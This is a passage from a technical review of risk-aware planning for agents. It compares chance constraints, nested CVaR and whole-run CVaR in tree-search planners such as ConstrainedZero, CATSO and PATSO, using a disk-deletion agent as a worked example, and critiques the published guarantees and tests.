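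Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on three tasks, with 100 runs of each. In this version of LightDark, the agent has to stop at the origin of the line, and stopping elsewhere is a failure. The second task is to keep an aircraft from coming too close to another, and the third is the carbon-storage problem, Spillpoint. The table gives the failure rate, followed by the average return:

| Version | LightDark (limit 1%) | Aircraft (limit 1%) | Carbon storage (limit 5%) |
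|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Action network without search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |
| Failure network with one step of search | 80%, 0.05 | 0%, −1.62 | 0%, 0.00 |

The full planner's failure probability was at or below every limit. On LightDark, it also outperformed a version that put failure into the reward, over a wide range of penalties. This is convenient for a designer, who can state the acceptable risk directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

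But 100 runs can't confirm that the failure rate is within a 1% limit. As with the disk agent's 100 deletions without a loss, the true rate could still be almost 3% if no run fails, and 4.7% if one does.

The other rows suggest that training accounts for most of the safety. The action network does nearly as well without search. In LightDark, though, an agent that chooses actions using only the failure predictor's risk estimates fails in 80% of runs. Two of the tasks are also weak tests of whether the risk recursion works over many steps, because they have no series of risks to combine. In LightDark the agent can fail only when it stops, and in the aircraft task only when the two aircraft pass.

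Zhitnikov and Indelman also object that nobody knows how much the network's error grows when the real environment differs from the simulator that produced its training data. The search can't detect this error if it uses the same simulator.

### What an adaptive threshold still guarantees

The fixed threshold probably did poorly because it can rule out every action. The planner multiplies each action's score by 0 if its risk is above the threshold and by 1 otherwise, so if every action is too risky, they all score 0 and the choice between them is arbitrary. The adaptive version always permits at least one action, so its advantage is probably weaker evidence for adapting the threshold than it seems. A fairer comparison would keep the threshold fixed and choose the least risky action when none passes.

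Moss and colleagues take the update rule from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping the error rate of a series of predictions close to a target. They write that the threshold converges to the desired limit, but the rule implies something else. Write $\Delta_0$ for the stated limit, $\Delta_n$ for the threshold after $n$ updates, $\eta$ for the step size, and $e_n$ for 1 if the estimated risk exceeds the threshold at update $n$ and 0 otherwise. The rule is $\Delta_n=\Delta_{n-1}+\eta(e_n-\Delta_0)$, and adding up $N$ updates gives

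$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e_n=\Delta_0+\frac{\Delta_N-\Delta_0}{\eta N}$$

As long as the threshold stays bounded, the last term vanishes as $N$ grows, so the share of updates with an estimate above the threshold converges to the limit. With a limit of 1%, the threshold can settle at 30% if only one estimate in a hundred is higher than that. The result doesn't guarantee that the chosen action fails at most 1% of the time. If the threshold is kept within the range of the estimates, even the convergence of the share is no longer guaranteed.

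This also explains why a larger step size made the agent riskier on LightDark while raising its return. With larger steps, the threshold rose faster towards the high end of the estimates. Moss and colleagues chose a step size of 0.00001, at which a thousand estimates in a row above the threshold would raise it by only one percentage point. So if every action looks much riskier than the limit, the adjustment to the lowest estimate must be what makes an action available.

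Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation can lead to deviations from the limit if the planner relies on approximations. The agent is still guaranteed to have an action available, and its options always include the one with the lowest estimated risk. An assessor should ask for a log of the estimated risk of each action the agent took, next to the stated limit, because the failure rate alone doesn't show how often the agent took an action whose estimated risk exceeded the limit.

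Discounting can hide risk even if the threshold is fixed. At $\delta=0.9$, a failure ten steps away keeps only 35% of its weight, so a 2% chance of disaster at that distance counts as 0.7% and passes a limit of 1%. In ConstrainedZero, a deeper search also makes the same plan look safer, because the discount applies to the steps searched but not within the network's own predictions. If the network predicts a 2% chance of failure, that counts as 1.8% when the search stops one step ahead and 0.7% when it stops ten steps ahead.

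*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives a correction for limits on discounted counts of unsafe steps, which in effect multiplies the limit by the weight of the final step. Here, this would reduce a limit of 1% over ten steps to 0.35%. The lower limit restores the guarantee but makes the planner needlessly strict about immediate dangers. For a task of fixed length, it is simpler not to discount failure.

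### A limit at every belief

Zhitnikov and Indelman keep the limit fixed. Their planner requires the robot to be safe with at least a set probability at every belief the search reaches. As soon as it samples a belief that breaks this rule, it deletes the action that led there. It also subtracts the runs through that action from the reward averages higher in the tree, so the deleted action no longer affects the robot's choice. The tree contains only permitted actions whenever the search stops. In simulations, the planner made much safer choices than the baseline, even after very short searches.

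With few simulations, though, the planner may not sample the observation that would reveal a danger. It therefore also checks the belief after each action but before any observation. This belief averages over all the observations the robot might receive. The check catches an action that is too risky on average, but it can miss one that is dangerous only after a rare observation.

The rule limits only the risk at each step, so risk can still accumulate over the whole plan. A designer who wants at most a 2% chance of failure over 20 steps has to set the limit for each belief at about 0.1%.

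Longer searches can also make this planner too cautious. If the model of the robot's motion allows arbitrarily large errors, however unlikely, every action eventually produces an unsafe belief, so the planner deletes every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore limit the motion model to physically possible movements.

### Failing on purpose, and failing badly

A chance constraint lets a planner use all of the risk it permits. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show that this can lead an agent to fail deliberately. In their smallest example, one action has zero cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the agent has to succeed at least 25% of the time at the lowest average cost, its best plan is to choose each action with equal probability, deliberately failing in half of all runs to keep the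 average cost down.

The same thing happened with a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target in at least 60% of runs while using little energy. The standard planner sometimes abandoned the delivery and used the energy this saved to take a long, safe route at other times. Schmid and colleagues instead minimise the energy used in successful runs only, so the robot saves nothing by giving up. Over 1,000 simulations, this reduced the average energy use of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. However, failed runs can then use a lot of energy, and the planner has to track the energy used so far as well as the state.

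They accept that trading failures for savings can be reasonable if the violation is reversible, as when an office gets a few degrees too warm. But it makes no sense to count the fuel an aircraft saves by crashing. The incentive to fail arises mainly when a planner minimises running costs that stop at failure. In Vulcan's tests, the agent collects positive rewards and loses all future ones if it fails, so it has no such incentive.

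A failure probability doesn't measure how severe a failure would be, and changing the objective doesn't fix that. If two deletions are equally risky and both meet the limit, the planner chooses the one that frees more space, even if it could destroy a hospital's only patient records and the other could destroy only an old log. Designers can reduce this problem by setting several limits. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies chance constraints that allow this, each of which limits the probability that a total, such as total harm, exceeds a threshold. A designer could allow a 2% chance of total harm above 10 and a 0.01% chance of total harm above 1,000.

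As with a harm budget, the planner then has to track the accumulated harm along with the state. Severity still makes no difference within each band, so a harm of 1,001 counts the same as a harm of a million.

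## Applying CVaR at every step

Unlike failure probability, CVaR takes the severity of harm into account. The easiest way to build it into a tree search is to put it in place of the average at every chance point:

$$N_\alpha(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s,a,s')+N_\alpha(s')\big],\qquad N_\alpha(s)=\min_a N_\alpha(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, and the agent picks actions only to limit harm. Applying CVaR at every step is called nested CVaR, or iterated CVaR in some papers.

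With a 10% tail, the disk agent scores deletion at 10 if the directory is unused, because the 1% chance of losing data makes up a tenth of the tail. If the directory is in use, the 5% chance makes up half the tail, so the score is 50. At the upper fork, the worst 10% of outcomes is exactly the in-use branch, so deletion scores 50, compared with 14 for CVaR over the whole run.

CVaR at 10% equals the highest expected harm that an opponent could cause by raising the probability of any outcome up to tenfold. In the disk example, the opponent reaches an expected harm of 50 by raising 1% to 10%, 5% to 50%, and the 10% chance that a directory is in use to 100%. Grand-Clément uses this correspondence to treat nested CVaR as a robust Markov decision process. The rule therefore suits a builder who suspects that the model understates the danger of each step by up to a factor of ten.

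### Plans that the agent will keep to

The recursion lets a planner work backwards from the leaves with one number at each point and no record of past harm. The agent's later choices also agree with its original plan, a property called time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines it as requiring that, if two plans do the same harm now and the first is no riskier than the second in any situation that may follow, the first is no riskier today.

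CVaR over the whole run lacks this property. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example, described here with the best outcome counted as a harm of 0. An agent can accept a guaranteed harm of 6 or take a gamble. The gamble does no harm 90% of the time. Otherwise it leads to a second choice between a guaranteed harm of 2 and a risky action that does a harm of 1 with probability 0.9 or 4 with probability 0.1.

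At the start, the plan to take the risky action has a whole-run CVaR at 10% of 1.3, compared with 2 for the plan to accept the certain harm. But if the agent recomputes CVaR at 10% when it reaches the second choice, the risky action scores 4, so the agent abandons the better plan. An agent using the nested recursion also chooses the certain harm at the second choice, but it already accounts for this when it computes a value of 2 for the gamble. It keeps to its plan, but that plan is worse by 0.7 on the whole-run measure.

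*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that ties can still make an agent's initial plan disagree with its later preferences. In the disk example, the root's score of 50 comes entirely from the in-use branch. Suppose the agent handled an unused directory carelessly, raising that branch's score from 10 to 40. The root would still score 50, so the plan would count as optimal, even though the agent would want to change it on finding the directory unused. Methods that compare whole plans by their root scores have this problem, which a backward pass avoids by picking the best action at every point.

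### A score that depends on how the tree divides up chance

People normally state their limits in terms of total harm, but the nested score isn't a function of how total harm is distributed. In each of these three trees, deletion loses data with probability 1.4%:

| How chance unfolds | Whole-run CVaR at 10% | Nested CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One fork with a 1.4% chance of loss | 14 | 14 |
| In use with probability 10%, then a 5% chance of loss; otherwise 1% | 14 | 50 |
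| In use with probability 10%, then a 14% chance of loss; otherwise none | 14 | 100 |

A builder can therefore change the score by modelling an event as one step or two, even though the danger stays the same. An assessor also can't check a nested score of 50 by simulating the agent many times and averaging the worst tenth of the runs, because that average would be close to 14. Grand-Clément writes that such measures have "strange estimation properties for the return".

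No choice of one-step rule fixes this for CVaR. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) restates a known result about coherent risk measures, which satisfy four standard axioms. Among the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the total, a planner can rebuild only expectation and the worst case from steps of the same kind.

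Grand-Clément adds the entropic risk measure, $\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E[e^{\lambda C}]$, which is not coherent. With $\lambda=0.05$ it scores all three trees at 22.4. However, it depends on the unit of harm. If the lost data were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the score would rise to 915 rather than increasing tenfold to 224, so the builder would have to choose $\lambda$ to suit the scale of harm.

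Nested CVaR never exceeds the whole-run CVaR at the product of the tail fractions, a bound by Xin and Shapiro that Pichler and Schlotter (2018) cite in *Martingale Characterizations Of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems*. With a 10% tail at each of two forks, the bound is the whole-run CVaR at 1%, which the third tree reaches. With six forks, it is the average harm over the worst millionth of runs.

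A builder can also use the bound to make the rule less cautious. Setting the tail at each of $T$ forks to $0.1^{1/T}$ keeps the nested score from exceeding whole-run CVaR at 10%. In the disk example, the tail is 31.6% at each fork, and deletion scores 7.2. Over 20 forks, the tail is 89% at each fork, so close to plain averaging that the planner may hardly be cautious at all.

### How caution builds up with depth

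Gagne and Dayan extend their example by placing a harm of 7 behind four successive forks, each of which leads towards it with probability 10%, so the harm has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring. At every fork, though, the worst 10% of outcomes is exactly the path towards the harm, so the recursion carries the full 7 back to the root. The agent then accepts the certain harm of 6 to avoid a gamble with an expected harm of about 0.2.

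*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives another example, a series of stages that each go well 90% of the time and badly 10% of the time. If each bad stage counts as a harm of 2, the expected harm over ten stages is 2 and the whole-run CVaR at 10% is 5.7. Nested CVaR is 20, which is the harm when every stage goes badly, an outcome with a one in ten billion chance.

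The effect of applying CVaR at every step depends on whether harms add up. Suppose the disk agent deletes several directories, and each deletion is a single fork with an independent 1.4% chance of loss. The directories may hold separate data worth 100 each, or every deletion may risk losing the same data, which would end the job.

| Job | Expected harm | Whole-run CVaR at 10% | Nested CVaR at 10% | Worst case |
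|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 deletions, separate data | 7 | 70 | 70 | 500 |
| 20 deletions, separate data | 28 | 134 | 280 | 2,000 |
| 5 deletions, same data | 6.8 | 68 | 53 | 100 |
| 20 deletions, same data | 24.6 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

When each deletion affects separate data, a loss from one can be offset by better outcomes from others over a whole run. Nested CVaR averages over the worst outcomes at every deletion, so its risk estimate increasingly exceeds the CVaR of the run's total loss as the number of deletions grows.

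With the same data, applying CVaR at every step raises the chance of loss at each step from 1.4% to 14%, and the score approaches the worst case as the number of steps increases. Gagne and Dayan derive the general rule that a failure chance of $h$ per step becomes $h/\alpha$, as long as $h$ is below $\alpha$. With a 10% tail, a 5% chance of dying at each step is therefore treated as a 50% chance.

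The last two rows also show that nested CVaR is not always the more cautious measure, as is commonly thought. When harm can happen only once, the worst 10% of whole runs can consist mostly or entirely of runs that fail. Nested CVaR multiplies the chance of failure at each step by only ten, so it gives a lower number than CVaR over whole runs.

How CVaR is applied can determine whether an agent attempts a task. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent moving on a grid. It earns 3 for reaching a goal on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left, and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom. Moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At a tail of 18%, an agent that judged the whole run from the start headed for the goal from every square. An agent that applied ordinary CVaR afresh at each step set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. The nested agent quit at once. At much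 smaller or larger tails, the three behaved more alike.

### CATSO and PATSO

Trinh and colleagues built nested CVaR into Monte Carlo tree search in two planners, Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism (CATSO) and Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism (PATSO). Both planners store a distribution of results for each action, instead of only a count and an average. They were designed for rewards, but restated in terms of harm, each simulated run goes as follows.

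1. At a decision point, the planner draws random probabilities for each action's stored results. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which stays close to the observed frequencies when there are many results and varies widely when there are few. This is Thompson sampling.
2. It computes each action's CVaR under the drawn probabilities and subtracts an exploration bonus of $C\,n^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the decision point, $n_a$ is the number of times it has tried the action, and $C$ is a constant. It takes the action with the lowest result.
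3. On reaching a new point, it plays on with a default policy.
4. On the way back up, it adds one result to the record of each action on the path: the harm of that step plus the discounted current estimate for the point that followed.
5. It recomputes each action's CVaR from the stored counts, without random draws, and passes upward the average of these CVaRs over the actions, weighted by visits.

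CVaR is calculated over the finite list of stored results. Suppose deletion has 200 results, with 20 close to 50 from the in-use branch and 180 close to 10 from the unused branch. The worst 10% are the 20 in-use results, so the score is about 50. If only 15 had come from the in-use branch, the worst 10% would include five results from the unused branch, and the score would be about $(15\times50+5\times10)/20=40$.

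Because the last step weights actions by visits, the estimate includes results from bad actions tried during exploration, as in ordinary MCTS. The records also include results from early in the search, when estimates deeper in the tree were poor. If ten early results are far too high, they make up the whole 10% tail after 100 runs and still a tenth of it after 1,000.

CATSO stores results on a fixed grid of values. It rounds each result to the nearest grid value and adds 1 to that value's count. Every count starts at 1, which matters more for CVaR than for an average. On a grid of 101 values from 0 to 100, if all 1,000 runs of an action were harmless, its CVaR at the 10% level would still be 46. After 10,000 harmless runs, it would be 5.

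PATSO stores the results and their counts, so it has no such starting bias, but it assigns zero probability to any harm not yet among those results. A version that caps the list's length to save memory merges the two closest values into their weighted average whenever the list is full.

Trinh and colleagues prove that after $n$ runs the expected error of the root estimate satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\big|\hat N_n(s_0)-N_\alpha(s_0)\big|\le \frac{C'}{\sqrt n}$$

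for some constant $C'$. The theorem assumes a tree of fixed depth, bounded rewards, finitely many possible next states after each action, and a single best action at every decision point. The estimates at the leaves must also converge at the same rate. The target is the nested CVaR of the tree with the default policy beyond its last layer, and the result concerns the accuracy of the root estimate rather than the quality of the chosen action.

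Approximate storage adds further error. For CATSO it is of order $\Delta/\alpha$, where $\Delta$ is the grid spacing. For capped PATSO it is of order $\varepsilon/\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far merging has shifted the stored distribution. When $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less, these bounds therefore multiply storage errors by at least ten. The CATSO term is pessimistic, since rounding every result by at most half a grid step can't move an action's CVaR by more than half a grid step. Merging is more worrying because it can pull a rare severe harm towards milder ones.

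### What the CATSO and PATSO tests measured

The experiments used a CATSO grid that stretches to fit new results and the capped version of PATSO, and the exact theorem covers neither. Trinh and colleagues ran five tasks with 50 random seeds and between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated runs per search, then tested each planner's choices in 200 more runs. The table gives the average return over the worst runs (higher is better), then the number of catastrophes per 200 runs. UCT is the ordinary planner.

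| Task and tail | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure, 25% | −10.0; 119.8 | 2.0; 0 | 2.0; 0 |
| Road network, 5% | −31.7; 2.8 | −31.4; 3.4 | −28.2; 0 |
| Cliff shortcut, 5% | −14.6; 8.1 | 0.0; 0 | 0.0; 0 |
| Betting, 25% | −16.0; 21.1 | −5.6; 2.0 | −13.7; 8.5 |
| Guarded maze, 25% | −0.132; 61.7 | −0.042; 1.3 | −0.039; 0 |

The improvement is large on most tasks, but CATSO did no better than UCT on the road network. The comparison also favours CATSO, because UCT and the two other baselines maximise average return and were not designed to avoid risk. In the treasure task, the gamble gives a reward of 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, an average of 194, while the safe option gives 2. Gambling is therefore the correct choice under UCT's objective, and it leads to the 120 catastrophes. A planner with a tuned penalty on harm, or one built for whole-run CVaR, would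 have been a more informative baseline.

The scores use whole-run CVaR, although CATSO and PATSO plan for nested CVaR. They are therefore more relevant to a user who cares about totals, but they don't directly test whether the planners achieved their own objective. Trinh and colleagues also report the gap between each planner's root estimate and the ideal nested value, but this gap is a poor guide to behaviour. CATSO had the smaller gap on the road network and in the maze, and PATSO had the smaller gap in betting, but in each case the other planner had the better return in its worst runs.

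Two features of the set-up limit what a safety assessor can learn from the tests. Some of the catastrophes were common, with a 60% chance of failure in the treasure task and a 40% chance of the highest cost on each stretch of highway. Trinh and colleagues also tuned the tail fraction for each task, whereas a designer would normally fix it in advance based on how much caution the task requires.

### Nested CVaR when the agent can't see the full state

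Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, extend the recursion to agents that hold a belief $b$, a probability distribution over possible states:

$$Q_\alpha(b,a)=c(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V_\alpha(b')\big]$$

Here $b'$ is the agent's belief after its next observation, and $c(b,a)$ is the average harm of the action under its present belief. The first term therefore averages over hidden danger, whatever the tail fraction. If the disk agent deletes without checking and the model counts the harm immediately, deletion scores 1.4. If the agent first learns whether the directory is in use but can't cancel the deletion, the score is 5, so deleting without checking looks safer. If the model instead counts the harm one step later, after the agent has observed whether the data survived, immediate deletion scores 14. A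 builder who wants the agent to be cautious about hidden states should count harm when the agent can observe it.

Pariente and Indelman first analyse a planner that tries every action and samples $N_b$ next beliefs for each. Its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_b}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, but with $m$ steps left the bound includes the factor

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{m-k}{\alpha^k}$$

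With three steps left, this is 6 for ordinary averaging and 123 for a 10% tail. With ten steps left, the values are 55 and about 1.2 billion. The guarantee shows that the method converges, but it is almost uninformative for a deep search with a small tail.

They then adapt two existing tree searches for continuous problems. POMCPOW simulates one possible state at a time, and PFT-DPW simulates whole beliefs, represented as sets of sampled states. The new versions have an exploration bonus that grows as the tail shrinks. They simulate each run to the full planning depth instead of finishing it with random play, because a planner can't update CVaR from a running average. At decision points they back up the best action's score, whereas CATSO and PATSO average over actions.

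Anyone implementing the published method should check two details. First, a formula for estimating CVaR averages the smallest samples, which are the best outcomes when the samples measure harm. Second, the POMCPOW version gives every distinct observation equal weight in the CVaR, regardless of its probability. This causes little error if observations are continuous and seldom repeat. But if the only possible observations were "data lost" and "data safe", a 1.4% chance of loss would count as 50%, and deletion would score 100 instead of 14.

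The tests used a version of LightDark and a pursuit game called LaserTag, in which the agent has noisy range sensors. Each planner had 4 seconds per decision and played 200 episodes. The table gives estimated nested CVaR at 10%, where lower is better.

| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, ordinary | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW, ordinary | 26.04 | 37.68 |
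| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51%, and here the planners are at least scored on the measure they optimise. But the estimates behind the scores are rough. They come from looking three steps ahead with five sampled next beliefs at each step, so the "worst 10%" is just the worst of the five samples. In 59% of such draws, none of the five falls in the true worst 10%. At 95% confidence, the theoretical error bound for these settings is about 1,000 times the range of a single step's harm, so it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Pariente and Indelman also don't report average cost, so it is unclear how much ordinary performance the planners lost by avoiding risk.

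## Measuring CVaR over the whole run

In the disk example, deletion loses the data in 1.4% of runs. The worst 10% of runs therefore includes that 1.4%, with a harm of 100, and another 8.6% with no harm, so its average harm is 14. A planner can't compute this average from one number per branch. An agent that recomputes it during the run may also abandon its own plan, as in Gagne and Dayan's example.

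Suppose the agent can abort when it finds the directory in use, and aborting always causes a harm of 20. If it plans to abort, 10% of runs have a harm of 20, and another 0.9% lose data from an unused directory. The worst 10% of runs are then the 0.9% with a harm of 100 and 9.1% with a harm of 20, so their average harm is 27.2.

| CVaR at 10% | Finish if in use | Abort if in use |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from the start | 14 | 27.2 |
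| Judged on finding the directory in use | 50 | 20 |

At the start, the best plan is to finish regardless of what the agent finds. If the agent then finds that the directory is in use and recomputes CVaR from there, it aborts. Both calculations are correct. At the start, there is only a 10% chance that the directory is in use, so the 5% loss rate in that case contributes only a small part of the tail. Once the agent knows the directory is in use, the same 5% makes up half of the new tail.

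The change of plan can make the agent worse off by its own original standard. At the start, the agent would have rejected an option that avoided deletion but caused a guaranteed harm of 20, because its original plan had a CVaR of 14. But if it starts deleting and always aborts when it finds the directory in use, its whole-run CVaR is 27.2, and its expected harm rises from 1.4 to 2.9.

### Why one number per branch isn't enough

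A backup cannot compute the CVaR of the whole run from only each branch's CVaR and probability. In the disk example, the branch CVaRs at 10% are 10 for an unused directory and 50 for one in use. If a certain harm of 50 replaces the 5% chance of losing data in the second branch, the branch CVaRs and probabilities stay the same, but the whole-run CVaR rises from 14 to 54.5.

CVaR over the whole run depends on how much each branch contributes to the overall tail. That contribution depends on the other branches and on the harm already done, so a planner has to carry some of this information down the tree.

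### Carrying the harm so far

Bäuerle and Ott published an exact remedy in 2011. It uses the threshold formula for CVaR from the first section, and minimises over plans as well as thresholds:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\mathbb E_\pi\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the inner problem is to minimise an expected value, the average excess of total harm over $z$. An ordinary backup can do this if the state includes $y$, the threshold minus the harm so far:

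$$X(s,y)=\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,X\big(s',\,y-c(s,a,s')\big)$$

At the end of a run, $X$ is $\max(-y,0)$. The planner solves this problem for a range of thresholds and keeps the best result. Kim and Min (2026) explain in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* that Bäuerle and Ott showed the agent needs no other information about its history.

For the disk agent, the expression in braces takes these values:

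| Threshold $z$ | Finish if in use | Abort if in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lowest number in each column is that plan's CVaR. Finishing has the lowest CVaR, at a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 20, the inner search would choose to abort instead, so the planner can't just guess the threshold. Apart from sampling error, a poor threshold can only overstate the harm, because the expression is never below the plan's true CVaR.

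The remedy also prevents the change of plan, as long as the agent keeps the same threshold when it replans. If an agent with a threshold of 0 finds the directory in use, it finishes, because the expected excess is 5 for finishing and 20 for aborting. It would abort only if it chose a new threshold.

Outside tree search, the remedy takes a lot of computation because accumulated harm can take any value, so even a small problem gains a continuous state. In a search tree that keeps different histories separate, each node already has a fixed accumulated harm, so the planner only has to score each complete run by its excess over the threshold. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCTS planner by Hayes and colleagues (2023) that works on the same principle. It tracks the total so far and applies a curved scoring function once, at the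 end of the run.

However, most runs then return a score of zero. Kim and Min point out that, near the best threshold, only about a tenth of runs carry any information about a 10% tail, and that information arrives only when the run ends. They propose a recursion that spreads the information over the steps. It estimates $g$, the chance that the run will end in the tail, and $f$, the expected remaining harm when runs outside the tail count as zero. Each step adds its harm, multiplied by $g$, to $f$, and the expected excess is $f-gy$. Kim and Min built this for learning a policy, not for tree search, and their proofs assume that no single total has a positive probability, which rules out cases like the disk example.

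### Carrying a risk level instead

Chow and colleagues proposed a more popular method in 2015, which has the planner track a tail fraction instead of the accumulated harm. The tail fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the planner can cover its range with a modest grid.

The method relies on a correct fact about any fixed plan. The worst 10% of runs may come partly from each branch. Suppose half of the disk agent's tail comes from each. The in-use branch then contributes the worst 50% of its runs, with an average harm of 10. The unused branch contributes its worst 5.6%, with an average harm of 18. The overall average is 14, the correct CVaR. In general,

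$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\zeta}\ \sum_{s}\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(C\mid s)$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of branch $s$, and $\zeta_s$ is the share of the tail that comes from it. The shares sum to 1, and none exceeds $p_s/\alpha$. An imaginary opponent picks the shares that make the harm as large as possible. Nested CVaR instead gives every branch a fresh tail of 10%.

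Chow and colleagues turned this into a recursion for choosing actions, where the agent picks the best action for each state and tail fraction. Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that this step is invalid. When the plan is fixed, only the opponent chooses. In the recursion, the agent also chooses, and it does so after the opponent has divided the tail, so it can respond to a division that no real agent observes.

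Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher is better, and measures CVaR over the worst 50% of outcomes. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it always receives 10. In the second, it can choose a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

| Plan | Worst half of runs | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
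| Safe | 0 in all of them | 0 |
| Gamble | −50 in 20% of all runs, 10 in another 30% | −14 |

The best attainable value is therefore 0. Randomising doesn't help, because mixing plans never beats the better plan on this measure.

In the recursion, let $\zeta$ be the share of the tail in the state where the agent has a choice. The safe action is worth $10-10\zeta$, and the gamble is worth the larger of $10-60\zeta$ and $90\zeta-50$. The opponent would set $\zeta=1$ if the agent could only take the safe action, giving a value of 0, and $\zeta=0.4$ if it could only gamble, giving −14. But the agent may take whichever action is worth more at the chosen $\zeta$, which is the safe action below 0.6 and the gamble above it. The opponent's best choice is therefore 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. The recursion returns this value even though no plan achieves it, and a finer grid of tail fractions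 doesn't change the result.

The recursion gives the right answer on some problems. In the disk example with the option to abort, it correctly returns 14, so a builder who tests it on a few small cases may not notice the error. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed it because the recursion works for evaluating a fixed policy. They also show that a similar recursion is valid for value-at-risk, where dividing the tail and choosing the agent's action are both maximizations, so their order doesn't matter.

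Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, identify the cause more precisely. A policy that depends on the tail fraction needs a fraction at every point that is consistent with its own behaviour, and such a fraction may not exist. In a version of Hau and colleagues' problem, the recursion assigns one state a tail of 50%, and the policy responds with a safe but poor action. With that action, the worst half of runs are exactly those that pass through this state, so the correct tail there is 100%. But with a tail of 100%, the policy would have taken a different action.

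They prove that the recursion can overrate a policy but never underrate it. Overrating is the dangerous error for a safety limit, because a plan can appear to meet the limit when it doesn't.

Godbout and Durand also show that the method can't provide one of its main attractions, a single policy that can be used for any starting tail. In their example, the best plans for starting tails of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a tail of 50%, but each requires a different action there. No algorithm can therefore find a single deterministic policy based on the state and tail fraction that is optimal for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk a designer cares about.

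### Tree search against an adversary with a budget

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes built a tree search on the risk-level recursion. Their agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so it starts with a prior over possible models and updates it along each path of the tree. The planner applies CVaR to the total return, so it guards against both an unfavourable model and bad luck within a model.

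After each of the agent's actions, an adversary in the search tree multiplies the outcome probabilities by factors of its choice. If the current tail fraction is $y$, no factor may exceed $1/y$, and after an outcome with factor $\xi$ the new fraction is $y\xi$. With an initial tail of 10%, the adversary can make any complete path at most ten times as likely. The adversary has infinitely many options, so the search adds them gradually, picking each new one with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the options already tried.

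Rigter and colleagues state that solving this game gives the best attainable CVaR. Their proof extends the result by Chow and colleagues, and Hau and colleagues list it among the claims they refute. The agent in the game sees the new tail fraction before it acts, so it learns how the adversary has divided the tail. On some problems, more simulation will therefore bring the root estimate closer to a value no policy can achieve. The planner is still usable as a heuristic, but its root estimate doesn't guarantee safety.

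Its test results don't depend on the faulty claim, because Rigter and colleagues measured the returns of 2,000 complete episodes. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units and has six chances to bet at unknown odds. In a driving task, it chooses among roads with unknown travel times. The table shows returns for a planner set to a 20% tail, so higher is better:

| Planner | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: mean | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: mean |
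|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse search | 20.1 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary search | 17.1 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

The gain in driving is clear, but the gain in betting is only about two standard errors. Both came with a much lower average return. With a 3% tail, the average over the worst 3% of driving episodes rose from 5.6 to 23.5, but the mean over all episodes fell to 29.6. In betting, the same setting gave a mean of 10.00, which is the starting sum, so the agent had almost stopped betting.

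Rigter and colleagues call the betting results near-optimal because a much slower method did only slightly better. Both methods use the same recursion, so comparing them can't show how far either is from the true optimum.

### CVaR-MCTS and Wasserstein-MCTS

The planners in Zhang, Ghosh and Lan's *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* instead maximise expected reward while keeping the whole-run CVaR of harm below a limit $\tau$. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with a stated probability and up to a stated error.

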